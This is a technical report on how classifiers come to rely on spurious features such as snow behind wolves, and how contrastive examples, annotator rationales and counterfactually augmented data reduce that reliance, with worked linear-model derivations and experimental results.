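# Contrastive examples as a way of teaching a model which features not to use

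## Models that reach right answers through the wrong features

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or documents, into categories. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they label examples with their correct categories and run an algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Because the labels don't include the reasons for the answers, a classifier can match every label using a property that has nothing to do with the category. One remedy is to add contrastive examples, which a person makes by changing an existing example only as much as needed to change its correct label. Only the altered part can then account for the new label. A related remedy changes a property that should not matter and keeps the label the same.

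Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier that has become a standard illustration of the problem. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore classified wolves in snow and huskies on grass correctly, but by using the background rather than the animal.

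The animal's build is the relevant feature in this example, meaning a property of the input that determines the correct label. Snow is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) makes the distinction statistically. "Robust" features have the same relation to the label in training and in later use, while the relation of spurious features to the label can change. The two definitions agree for wolves and huskies, because a wolf's build still identifies it in summer, when the snow is gone.

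Such cases also arise without anyone arranging them. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a network to tell diseased from healthy sugar beet leaves. It reached 99% accuracy on images that record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph. They found this suspicious for a hard task, and explanations of the network's answers highlighted the agar, the gel on which the leaf samples lay. Newer models have the problem too. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports an image network that relies on graffiti to recognise freight cars and on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model that answers questions about pictures, on images that kept an object's usual surroundings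 but left out the object. The model reported the missing object as present in 56 to 65% of cases. This shows that the model relies on context, but not how it came to do so in training.

### Why more correct labels do not help

Suppose a developer who distrusts the wolf classifier adds a thousand more correctly labelled photographs, but again every wolf is in snow and no husky is. The rules "wolves have a certain build" and "wolves are where the snow is" both fit all the labels, so the new photographs support them equally.

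*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of the same ambiguity. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. A person would sort them by shape, but the network sorted them by location. It did well on new images with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to chance. The training images fit both rules, and the intended one depended on what people wanted from the classifier, so the network could not have learned it from the images alone.

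Ordinary testing misses a model's reliance on a spurious feature, because developers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, and the feature goes along with the label in both. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) measured how much such a split can hide by adding a small grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Without the squares, the same network had scored 98% and 96%, so the misleading feature had raised the training score, which developers see first. A test on data where the spurious feature no longer goes along with the label as it did in training is called an out-of-distribution test.

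Held-out accuracy can favor the classifier that generalizes worse. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts from the same source but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. A second version, trained after many of the words that would not generalize had been removed by hand, reached 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages.

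Real data are seldom as clean as 20 hand-picked photographs. In those newsgroups, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of the posts containing it belonged to the atheism group. The labels on the remaining 1% are evidence against the rule "Posting means atheism", but a learner that tolerates a few errors can ignore them and lose almost no training accuracy. A larger dataset does not solve the problem by itself. Geirhos and colleagues note that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, as one would expect if the extra pictures come from the same snowy places.

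### The linear score and the margin

The ambiguity is easy to see in a linear classifier, which computes a score as a weighted sum of features:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Here x₁ and x₂ are the features of an input x, the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each one counts, and b is a constant. Let the label y be +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky, so that a positive score means "wolf". The answer is correct when y·s(x) is above zero. Many learners ask for more and require

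y·s(x) ≥ 1

so that each training example lies on the correct side with some room to spare. That room is the margin. A support vector machine, a common linear learner, looks for the smallest weights (by the sum of their squares) that meet this condition on the training examples, and pays a penalty for each example that falls short.

Let x₁ be +1 for a wolf's build and −1 for a husky's, let x₂ be +1 for snow and −1 for none, and let b be zero. In every training photograph both features equal y, so the margin condition is always w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The model can satisfy it by putting all the weight on the animal's build or all of it on the snow. Ten thousand more such photographs would only repeat the same inequality.

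The preference for small weights determines which weights the classifier learns, but for a reason unrelated to wolves. The smallest weights are ½ and ½, so a husky in snow scores exactly zero. If snow is the stronger signal, say because it fills most of the frame and x₂ takes the values +2 and −2, the smallest weights that meet the condition are 0.2 for the animal and 0.4 for the snow. A husky in snow then scores −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and the classifier labels it a wolf.

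Joshi and He prove a version of this for noisy features. In their model, each feature varies at random around an average that depends on the label, and a linear model learns by least squares from unlimited examples. The best fit still puts weight on the spurious features because, in the training data, they are related to the label in the same way as the relevant ones. A model that would also work on other data gives them zero weight, but it predicts the training labels slightly less well.

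### Seeing which features a prediction used

A local explanation lists the features that drove one particular prediction. In a linear classifier with two features, the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ give each feature's contribution. A deep network has no such simple breakdown, so the explanation has to be estimated. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method for this called LIME. It divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the classifier's output on each copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily, and reports the patches with the largest weights in that model.

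In a test of whether explanations help people, 27 graduate students saw ten of the wolf classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, and all the students had taken a machine learning course, but the change is large.

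An explanation made by covering parts of an image can understate a spurious feature if the covering fails to remove it. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, point out that the usual method fills each patch with its own average colour, which hides very little when the patch is already nearly uniform, as snow is. When they covered all but one patch of a dog photograph this way, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%, compared with 83% for the original. When they painted the same patches black instead, its top answer became "Siberian husky".

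### A person in the loop

Once a person can see that the classifier used the snow, they can try to train it not to. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) describe a procedure for this, which they call explanatory interactive learning. The learner selects an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation of the prediction. A person checks both and corrects any errors. The learner then retrains with the corrections, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

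Each round ends in one of three cases:

- **Right for the right reasons.** The classifier calls a wolf a wolf, and the explanation highlights the animal. The person does nothing.
- **Wrong for the wrong reasons.** The classifier calls a husky in snow a wolf. The person supplies the correct label. Teso and Kersting treat the explanation as wrong too, but do not ask for a correction to it.
- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The classifier calls a wolf in snow a wolf, and the explanation highlights the snow. The label needs no change, so the person gives an explanation correction, a statement that the snow should not count.

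Ordinary labelling can't correct a model that reaches the right answer through the wrong features, because annotators can correct only the label, which is already right. An explanation correction is the set of components that have a non-zero weight in the explanation and that the annotator judges irrelevant.

Teso and Kersting also tested how well people can judge what a classifier has learned without seeing explanations. They showed 17 students three training sessions for a made-up image classifier. The images, predictions and labels were identical in each session, and only the explanations differed. Six students believed that the classifier had learned the correct rule when there were no explanations, compared with 11 when the explanations settled on the correct pixels and 2 when they never did.

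The loop also depends on people giving usable corrections. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 713 participants reviewed boxes that a fictitious classifier had supposedly drawn around faces in blurred photographs, and moved the misplaced ones. Their corrections were generally good, and the order in which good and bad boxes appeared made only a small and inconsistent difference. However, the task required no special knowledge, whereas it takes a plant scientist to know that agar is irrelevant to diagnosing a leaf disease.

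### Three kinds of added example

A correction has to reach the training algorithm in some form. Ross and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective whenever the output is sensitive to regions that a person has marked as irrelevant, which requires a model whose gradients the developer can compute. Adding examples to the training set works with nearly any learner. There are three main kinds, shown here for a photograph of a wolf in snow:

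| Picture | Animal | Background | What training asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | wolf | snow | "wolf" |
| Masked contrast example | wolf with its head and body painted out | snow | a less confident "wolf" than for the original |
| Contrastive example | husky in the same pose | the same snow | "husky" |
| Counterexample | the same wolf | grass | "wolf" |

A masked contrast example is a copy of an input with the rationale removed, which is the part that an annotator marks as the reason for the label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced the idea in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, where annotators highlighted the telling phrases in film reviews. They describe the problem as "credit assignment", because many features of an example could be responsible for its label and the learner has to work out which ones were. The copy gets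 no new label, and training only requires the original to score higher than the copy for the correct label, by a set amount.

A contrastive example is a copy of a training example, edited so that the correct answer changes. If a photo of a wolf in snow is edited to show a husky in the same snow, the snow appears once with each label, so a model cannot use it to tell the two animals apart. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applied this idea to text, and a training set with such copies added is called counterfactually augmented data. A counterexample instead keeps the animal and changes the snow. CAIPI, an algorithm by Teso and Kersting, makes counterexamples from a person's corrections to the model's explanations.

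These methods require different knowledge. A person must know which features identify a wolf to mask the evidence or flip the label, but doesn't need to have noticed the snow. Making a counterexample requires someone to suspect the snow first, which can be the hard part. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which looks for unexpected associations in models that handle both images and text, calls finding them an ongoing challenge, since nobody has a list of a model's biases in advance.

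The rest of this report uses the names in the table because the literature has no settled ones. Zaidan and colleagues call their masked copies "contrast examples", and Teso and Kersting call the same copies "contrastive examples". "Counterexample" ordinarily means any case that refutes a claim, so a husky in snow and a wolf on grass both refute "snow means wolf". Teso and Kersting use the word only for copies with an unchanged label, as do Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026), where they alter the background around a photographed person. But Teso's later survey with Stammer and colleagues, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), classifies CAIPI under adjusted attributions and lists "counter examples" as the feedback in two other systems.

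The term "counterfactual" causes the most confusion. Joshi and He use it for a minimal edit that flips the true label. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) uses it for the closest input on which the model's prediction changes, and counts it among "contrastive explanations". If the wolf in the snow classifier's picture is moved onto grass, the prediction flips to "husky" while the true label is still "wolf". The edited picture is therefore a counterfactual only under the second definition, and judged by its true label it is a counterexample.

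## Copies with the evidence removed

Masked contrast examples take little work to make, because an annotator only marks the evidence while reading and a program deletes it. In the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues used, the evidence was any word or phrase that indicated whether to see the film, such as "the romance was enchanting" in a positive review or "don't go see this movie" in a negative one. Annotators could skim plot summaries and didn't have to find every such phrase. They also didn't need to know the classifier's features, since they marked stretches of text.

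For each highlighted phrase, the program makes a copy of the review without that phrase, so a review with eight rationales yields eight copies. Deleting one compliment seldom turns praise into criticism, so Zaidan and colleagues call the copy only "not-quite-as-positive". Zaidan and Eisner (2008) point out in *Modeling Annotators* that the classifier may even misclassify the copy.

### From a deleted phrase to a training example

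Let x be the features of the original review, v those of the copy, and w the weights, so that w·x is the weighted sum from the linear score. The label y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The contrast constraint is

y·(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

where μ (mu) is a margin that the developer sets. A positive review must score at least μ higher than its copy, and a negative review at least μ lower.

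Some highlighted phrases matter less than the annotator thought, so the support vector machine can violate a constraint at a price. The shortfall is called slack and written ξ. With i numbering the reviews and j the copies of each review, the learner looks for the weights that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ + C_contrast Σᵢⱼ ξᵢⱼ

subject to

yᵢ (w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

yᵢ w·(xᵢ − vᵢⱼ) ≥ μ(1 − ξᵢⱼ)

with no slack below zero. The first two terms of the objective and the first constraint make up the ordinary support vector machine, with its preference for small weights and its penalty for reviews that miss the margin. The remaining term and constraint are the addition. C_contrast sets the price of ignoring a rationale, and Zaidan and colleagues advise keeping it below C when the rationales are noisier than the labels.

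Dividing the contrast constraint by μ gives

yᵢ w·[(xᵢ − vᵢⱼ)/μ] ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ

This is the ordinary margin condition with (x − v)/μ in place of a review. A developer can therefore compute (x − v)/μ, give it the original's label and add it to the training set as one more example, which Zaidan and colleagues call a pseudoexample. Standard software can then train the model, provided it accepts a separate penalty for each example. The constant b is part of both scores and cancels in the difference, so a pseudoexample has a 0 in the column where ordinary reviews have a 1.

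For example, a positive review might consist of three words, "superb Friday matinee", of which the annotator highlights "superb". Each feature is 1 if its word is present and 0 otherwise, and b is zero.

| | superb | Friday | matinee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy, v | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference, x − v | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudoexample for μ = ½ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The label alone requires w₁ + w₂ + w₃ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are ⅓ each. The pseudoexample adds 2w₁ ≥ 1, so "superb" needs a weight of at least ½. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are ½, ¼ and ¼. The original now scores 1 and the copy ½, which is still positive but less so. If μ is 1 instead, the weights become 1, 0 and 0.

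Pseudoexamples from real reviews are also mostly zeros, because the original and the copy differ only in the deleted phrase. Even a word in that phrase, such as "the", gets a zero if it also occurs elsewhere in the review, because Zaidan and colleagues recorded only whether a word occurs, not how often.

### The film-review experiment

The data were 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative. One author highlighted rationales in 1,800 of them, about 8.5 per review, and the other 200 served as the test set. With 1,600 training reviews, the most used, an ordinary support vector machine reached 88.5% accuracy, and one with the contrast constraints reached 92.2%. That is a 32% reduction in errors, though it amounts to about seven of the 200 test reviews. The improvement was statistically significant at every training size.

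Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on parts of the reviews. Removing the rationales from the training reviews made accuracy significantly worse, so the highlighted phrases held much of the usable evidence. Training on only the rationales was worse still. Treating each rationale as a separate training example helped somewhat, but accuracy was still lower than with whole reviews. The unmarked text evidently contains useful signals too, which a method that excluded it would lose. The contrast constraint keeps the full review in the training set and adds the annotator's hint.

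Four people were timed labelling some reviews without giving reasons and others while also marking rationales. With rationales, three of them took 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 times as long for the same amount of text. The fourth, who was the fastest at labelling alone, took 4.5 times as long. The extra time was low for most of them because a reader has to find some evidence anyway to choose a label.

Whether rationales are worth the extra time depends on what else the annotator could do with it. Accuracy was 89.3% with 800 reviews that all had rationales, compared with 88.5% with 1,600 reviews that had only labels. If rationales double the time per review, the two options take about the same time, and rationales give slightly higher accuracy. For the annotator who needed 4.5 times as long, labeling more reviews might have been a better use of the time. Adding rationales to only half the reviews takes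 less time and reduces accuracy only slightly, to 89.2% with 800 training reviews. With 1,600 training reviews, half of them with rationales, accuracy was 91.7%.

The least thorough annotator marked 5 rationales per review, and the most thorough marked more than 11. However, 91% of the phrases the least thorough annotator marked overlapped with one that somebody else had marked. The annotators did disagree over mixed verdicts. One took a sentence that began "Even with its numerous flaws" as support for a positive label, and another marked part of it as support for a negative one.

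### The words nobody highlighted

In the three-word review with μ at ½, "Friday" still has a weight of ¼. The pseudoexample has a zero in that column, so it doesn't directly constrain the word's weight, which fell from ⅓ only because "superb" now supplies more of the required margin. If "Friday" is correlated with positive labels throughout the training data, a review that mentions Friday and expresses no opinion will still score above zero. Masked contrast examples mainly teach a classifier which features to use, and they reduce its reliance on spurious features only as a side effect.

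The side effect can still be large. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, trained the same kind of support vector machine on 1,200 of the annotated film reviews and tested it on text from other sources:

| Test text | Accuracy with labels only | Accuracy with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews from the same collection | 75.2% | 79.1% |
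| Short excerpts from film reviews | 49.7% | 65.6% |
| Amazon product reviews | 50.9% | 68.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Tweets | 49.8% | 58.0% |

The difference on the original collection was not statistically significant, but most of the other differences were far larger. However, the baseline was weak. It did little better than guessing outside its own collection, and even within that collection it scored 13 points below the 2007 classifier, which had more training data and carefully tuned settings. The gains might have been smaller over a better baseline.

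Teso and Kersting wanted to tell a classifier directly which words to stop using, so they built the contrast from the words that its explanations wrongly marked as relevant. Changing only which word is deleted would not work, because deleting an irrelevant word should leave the score unchanged. If the program deletes "Friday" and applies the constraint as it stands, the pseudoexample becomes (0, 2, 0) with a positive label, and training increases the weight of "Friday".

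Teso and Kersting write that they adapted the method to use only the falsely relevant words, but they don't spell out the new constraint. One version that works keeps "superb matinee" as a positive example that must reach the full margin. The smallest weights are then ½ for "superb", 0 for "Friday" and ½ for "matinee". This kind of copy, a counterexample, removes the reliance on "Friday" but gives "superb" no advantage over "matinee", so the annotator would have to correct that separately.

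Teso and Kersting tested their version on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, with headers and footers removed. The model was logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, and the posts with the least certain predictions were selected for labeling. A program acting as the annotator treated about a fifth of the words, selected automatically, as relevant and flagged any other word that appeared in a LIME explanation. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019), the published version of the study, presents the test as a demonstration that their procedure can incorporate other people's correction methods.

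With corrections, the explanations matched the relevant words consistently better than without them, both on the test posts and on the posts the model had selected as queries. The only evidence on accuracy is a plot in the appendix to the 2018 version, and neither version claims an improvement for this test. The experiment therefore supports the claim that corrections changed which words the model used, but not that they improved classification. The simulated annotator is another weakness. If the automatic selection favoured words that predict the label in these posts, the annotator could have approved spurious words along with relevant ones. Unlike a person, it also never overlooked a mistake.

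### Rationales without annotators

In *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010) tested whether a program could also do the highlighting, using the same film reviews. They ran OpinionFinder, an existing tool that detects positive and negative phrases, and extended each phrase it found to the whole sentence. They kept only the sentences whose tone matched the review's label, because a positive review can contain harsh words about a villain. Each remaining sentence served as a rationale in the contrast constraint.

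| Source of the rationales | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 88.56% |
| Randomly chosen sentences | 90.00% |
| Human annotator | 91.61% |
| OpinionFinder | 91.78% |
| OpinionFinder and human annotator together | 92.50% |

The automatic rationales did as well as the human ones, although the two overlapped only moderately. A plain list of about 8,000 positive and negative words, used in the same way, gave 91.39%. These resources also contain human knowledge, since people built the word list and labeled the text that OpinionFinder learned from. A new task without such resources would still need annotators.

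It is harder to explain why random sentences produced nearly half of the improvement that human rationales did, since nobody had judged them to be relevant. On Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos, they did about as well as the more careful methods. For books, accuracy rose from 80.20% to 82.05% with random sentences and to 82.75% with the word list. Yessenalina and colleagues suspect that product reviews are so short and focused that almost any sentence in them is a good rationale. That explanation fits film reviews less well, because only about a quarter of their sentences express opinions. Some of the benefit may come simply from requiring each piece of a review to support the label, regardless of which pieces are chosen. Higher accuracy with rationales therefore cannot be credited to the annotator's judgement without a comparison with random ones.

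### What replaced the linear models

Zaidan and Eisner soon dropped the copies. Their later method trains the classifier to predict the label and, at the same time, trains a second model to predict which words the annotator highlighted. The second model's only information about a word's identity is the classifier's weight for it, so if annotators keep highlighting "great", the classifier has to give "great" a larger weight for the second model to predict this. With 100 training reviews and the original annotator's rationales, this method raised accuracy from 71% to 76%, while masked copies raised a support vector machine's accuracy from 72% to 75%. The newer method was also more accurate with larger training sets, though not always significantly.

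After neural networks took over text classification, researchers kept using rationales in other forms. Katakkar and colleagues tested two of them on ELECTRA, a network pretrained on general text. In the more successful form, one network learns to pick out the words an annotator would highlight, and a second classifies the review from those words alone. Accuracy on the original film reviews barely changed, from 93.2% to 93.1%, but on Yelp reviews it rose from 79.0% to 94.7%. Rationales alone had done badly in the 2007 experiment, but that classifier was trained on extracts and tested on whole reviews, whereas this one is trained and tested on extracts.

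ELECTRA did no better with rationales on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and on some test sets it did worse. Katakkar and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Annotators highlighted about 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but about 80% of those in the inference data. "Amazing" is praise in most reviews, but hardly any word signals a contradiction by itself, so the words highlighted in one inference example are little help with the next.

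Another approach adds a penalty during training when a network's attention differs from the annotator's highlights. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much the network draws on each word of its input. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this approach on four small language models and six datasets. It helped BERT, an older network, on subjects that were absent from its training data, but the results varied across tasks and models. They also measured how well each model could predict the label from the highlighted words alone, and found that a good score did not mean that training with the highlights would help.

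*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) tested whether rationales help models classify pathology reports by the site of the original cancer. Rationales improved the models modestly, but training on additional labelled reports improved them more. The study recommends putting the effort into new reports when accuracy is the goal.

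The original method is hard to apply to images because there is no obvious way to delete part of one. Most words are missing from most reviews, so a review without "superb" looks normal, but a patch of pixels has no natural empty value. Zaidan and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 8, which an annotator distinguishes from a 0 by the crossing in the middle. Painting the crossing white or black would create new shapes that the classifier might react to.

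Instead of editing the images of sugar beet leaves, Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty of Ross and colleagues to a late layer of the network rather than to the pixels. Accuracy on the ordinary leaf images fell from 99% to 95%. When they replaced the background in the test images with average values from the training images, the network trained with the penalty reached 82% and the one trained without it reached 50%. When the averages came only from the areas outside the leaf, the network trained with the penalty reached 87% and the other reached 81%.

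## Examples edited until the label changes

Deleting the evidence for an example's label may leave a copy with no clear label. If a person instead replaces that evidence with evidence for another label, the result is a contrastive example, which any learner can use as an ordinary training example. The idea is older than the statistical methods that now rely on it.

### Near misses

*Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970) presented a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from a few scenes of toy blocks. The program described each scene as a network of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches". It compared each new scene with its stored description of the concept and revised that description to account for the difference. Much of the teaching relied on what Winston called near misses, scenes that are not examples of the concept but differ only slightly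 from one that is.

| Scene | Label | What the program added to its description |
|---|---|---|
| Two upright blocks with a brick across the top | arch | the whole scene |
| The same blocks with the uprights touching | not an arch | the uprights must not touch |
| The same blocks with the top one unsupported | not an arch | the uprights must support the top block |
| A wedge across the top instead of a brick | arch | the top block can be any prism |

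The second and third scenes are near misses. A random heap of blocks isn't an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program could not determine which difference mattered. The scene with the wedge is a counterexample.

The program could learn from single scenes because it started with a small vocabulary of relations and treated some differences as more important than others. Even so, a bad choice or order of scenes could lead it to the wrong concept. A classifier that counts words has no such vocabulary, and one near miss barely changes its weights, so it needs many near misses.

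### Revised reviews and sentences

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected thousands of such edits for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two of them. The workers had to revise the review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions, dropped 60 reviews that had no acceptable revision, and kept one revision of each remaining review. This left 2,440 pairs, of which 1,707 were for training. Here is part of one pair:

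| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" | "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie" |
| Rating in the text | 3 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |
| Label | negative | positive |

The words "sports movie" now occur once with each label, like the snow behind the wolf and the husky.

Other workers inserted unflattering adjectives, put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic. There was usually more than one way to reverse a review. When two workers revised the same review, both had changed only about a quarter of the positions that either had changed. The overlap was 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest.

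The second task was natural language inference, with sentence pairs from a collection called SNLI. Each pair has a premise, which describes a scene, and a hypothesis, which follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the two other labels, workers revised one sentence to make that label correct and left the other sentence alone. For instance, "Students are indoors" follows from a premise about students in a lecture hall, and a worker changed it to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. Three other workers checked each new label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The final training set had about 1,700 original pairs and 6,664 revised ones.

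### Why the spurious weight disappears

In Joshi and He's linear model, least squares puts weight on spurious features. The same model shows how these edits can remove a spurious feature that nobody has identified. The simplest case has one relevant feature, xᵣ, and one spurious feature, xₛ. For film reviews, xᵣ could measure how much a review praises the film, and xₛ how much it sounds like a review of a romance rather than a horror film.

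The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, xᵣ varies around an average of yμᵣ with variance σᵣ², and xₛ varies independently around yμₛ with variance σₛ². A least-squares learner chooses the weights wᵣ and wₛ that make wᵣxᵣ + wₛxₛ as close as possible to y, measured by the average squared difference. With unlimited examples, those weights satisfy

(σᵣ² + μᵣ²) wᵣ + μᵣμₛ wₛ = μᵣ

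μᵣμₛ wᵣ + (σₛ² + μₛ²) wₛ = μₛ

The right-hand sides are the average products of each feature with the label, and μᵣμₛ is the average product of the two features with each other. The solution is

wᵣ = μᵣσₛ² / D

wₛ = μₛσᵣ² / D

where D = σᵣ²σₛ² + σᵣ²μₛ² + σₛ²μᵣ². The spurious weight is zero only if the spurious feature is unrelated to the label (μₛ = 0) or the relevant feature has no noise (σᵣ² = 0). If all four quantities are 1, both weights are ⅓.

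Now an editor makes a copy of every example. The edit moves xᵣ by −2yμᵣ, from the average for one class to the average for the other, and leaves xₛ alone. The copy gets the label −y. Three averages determine what happens when the learner trains on the originals and copies together:

- **The spurious feature and the label.** Their average product is μₛ in the originals. In the copies, xₛ is the same but the label has the opposite sign, so the average is −μₛ. Over the whole set it is zero.
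- **The relevant feature and the label.** Both change sign in the copies, so their average product is still μᵣ.
- **The two features.** Their average product is μᵣμₛ in the originals and −μᵣμₛ in the copies, which also gives zero overall.

The equations therefore separate into

(σᵣ² + μᵣ²) wᵣ = μᵣ

(σₛ² + μₛ²) wₛ = 0

and wₛ must be zero. With all four quantities at 1, the weights change from ⅓ and ⅓ to ½ and 0. Joshi and He prove the same result for any number of features. The same happens to any relevant feature the editor leaves alone, and Joshi and He blame such incomplete edits for some of the method's failures.

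The edit also has to replace the praise with criticism. Suppose the workers only remove the praise, so that xᵣ moves to zero, and still label the copy negative. With the same numbers, the weights become about 0.36 for praise and −0.09 for genre. The copies now have a negative label but contain no criticism, so the learner fits them partly by giving the romantic tone a negative weight.

### Accuracy on original, revised and unfamiliar text

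Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained five kinds of classifier on the film reviews. The table gives the results for a linear support vector machine and for BERT, a network already trained on a large amount of general text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
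| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both, 3,400 in all | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear model trained on originals did no better than chance on the revised reviews, which had most of the same words but different labels. When trained only on the revised reviews, it did poorly on the originals, because it had learned to associate the unedited words with the wrong labels. When trained on both sets, it did well on each. Both models scored less than two points lower on the original test when trained on the combined set than when trained on the same number of originals.

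The linear model's weights changed as the derivation predicts. When it trained on one set alone, its strongest predictors included "romantic" and "horror", along with words with as little meaning as "my" and "your". Editors had no reason to change these words, which stopped being predictive when the model trained on both sets together.

To test how well the unedited text predicted the label, the researchers deleted the edited phrases from the original training reviews and trained models on the rest. The remaining text should not have determined whether a review was positive. The linear model still reached 57.8% accuracy on intact test reviews, and a small recurrent network reached 60.2%. BERT scored 49.2%, so it learned nothing useful from the remaining text.

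A revised test set favours a model that has trained on revised text. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, so the edits left traces that a model might learn. Text from elsewhere gives a fairer comparison, again with 3,400 training reviews in each case:

| Test text | Linear, originals only | Linear, originals and revised | BERT, originals only | BERT, originals and revised |
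|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Tweets | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The combined set gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons across the five classifiers. The largest gain was on Amazon reviews, where the recurrent network improved from 65.9% to 82.7%. These out-of-distribution tests are the best evidence that the method helps with sentiment.

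### Adding noise to the edited words

If the edited words really correspond to the relevant feature, the formulas for the weights imply that adding noise to that feature should push a learner towards the spurious one, and adding noise to the spurious feature should do the reverse. Starting from weights of ⅓ and ⅓, raising σᵣ² from 1 to 4 gives 1/9 for the relevant feature and 4/9 for the spurious one. Raising σₛ² instead swaps the two weights.

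Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, derived similar predictions from their own linear models and tested them on the original film reviews. They replaced either the words that editors had changed or all the other words with random ones, and retrained the classifiers. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had replaced every word of the given kind:

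| Classifier and test text | Edited words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, film reviews | −11 | −10 |
| Linear, Yelp reviews | −28.7 | +1.5 |
| BERT, film reviews | −18.4 | −16.1 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | −31.4 | −13.6 |

On film reviews, the two kinds of noise did about equal damage. On Yelp, losing the edited words did far more damage, which fits the idea that they carry the signal that still works on other data. The predicted improvement appeared only for the linear model, and it was small. When Kaushik and colleagues chose the words by a network's attention or gradients instead of by human edits, the results no longer followed the predicted pattern.

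The inference experiment used only pairs with at least ten words marked as relevant. Replacing those words reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.6% to 71.9% on similar pairs, and from 75.6% to 53.3% on part of MNLI, a collection of inference pairs from more varied sources. Replacing the unmarked words reduced it only to 85.4% and 70.8%. However, many of the pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, so replacing the marked words destroyed more of their text.

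### No gain for inference

The first inference results looked as promising as those for sentiment. SNLI has a well-known flaw: the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained a network on only the hypotheses, and it chose the correct label for 69% of the test pairs. In the revised data, the same hypothesis occurs with different premises and different labels. A network trained on revised hypotheses alone scored 32.4%, slightly worse than always giving the most common label.

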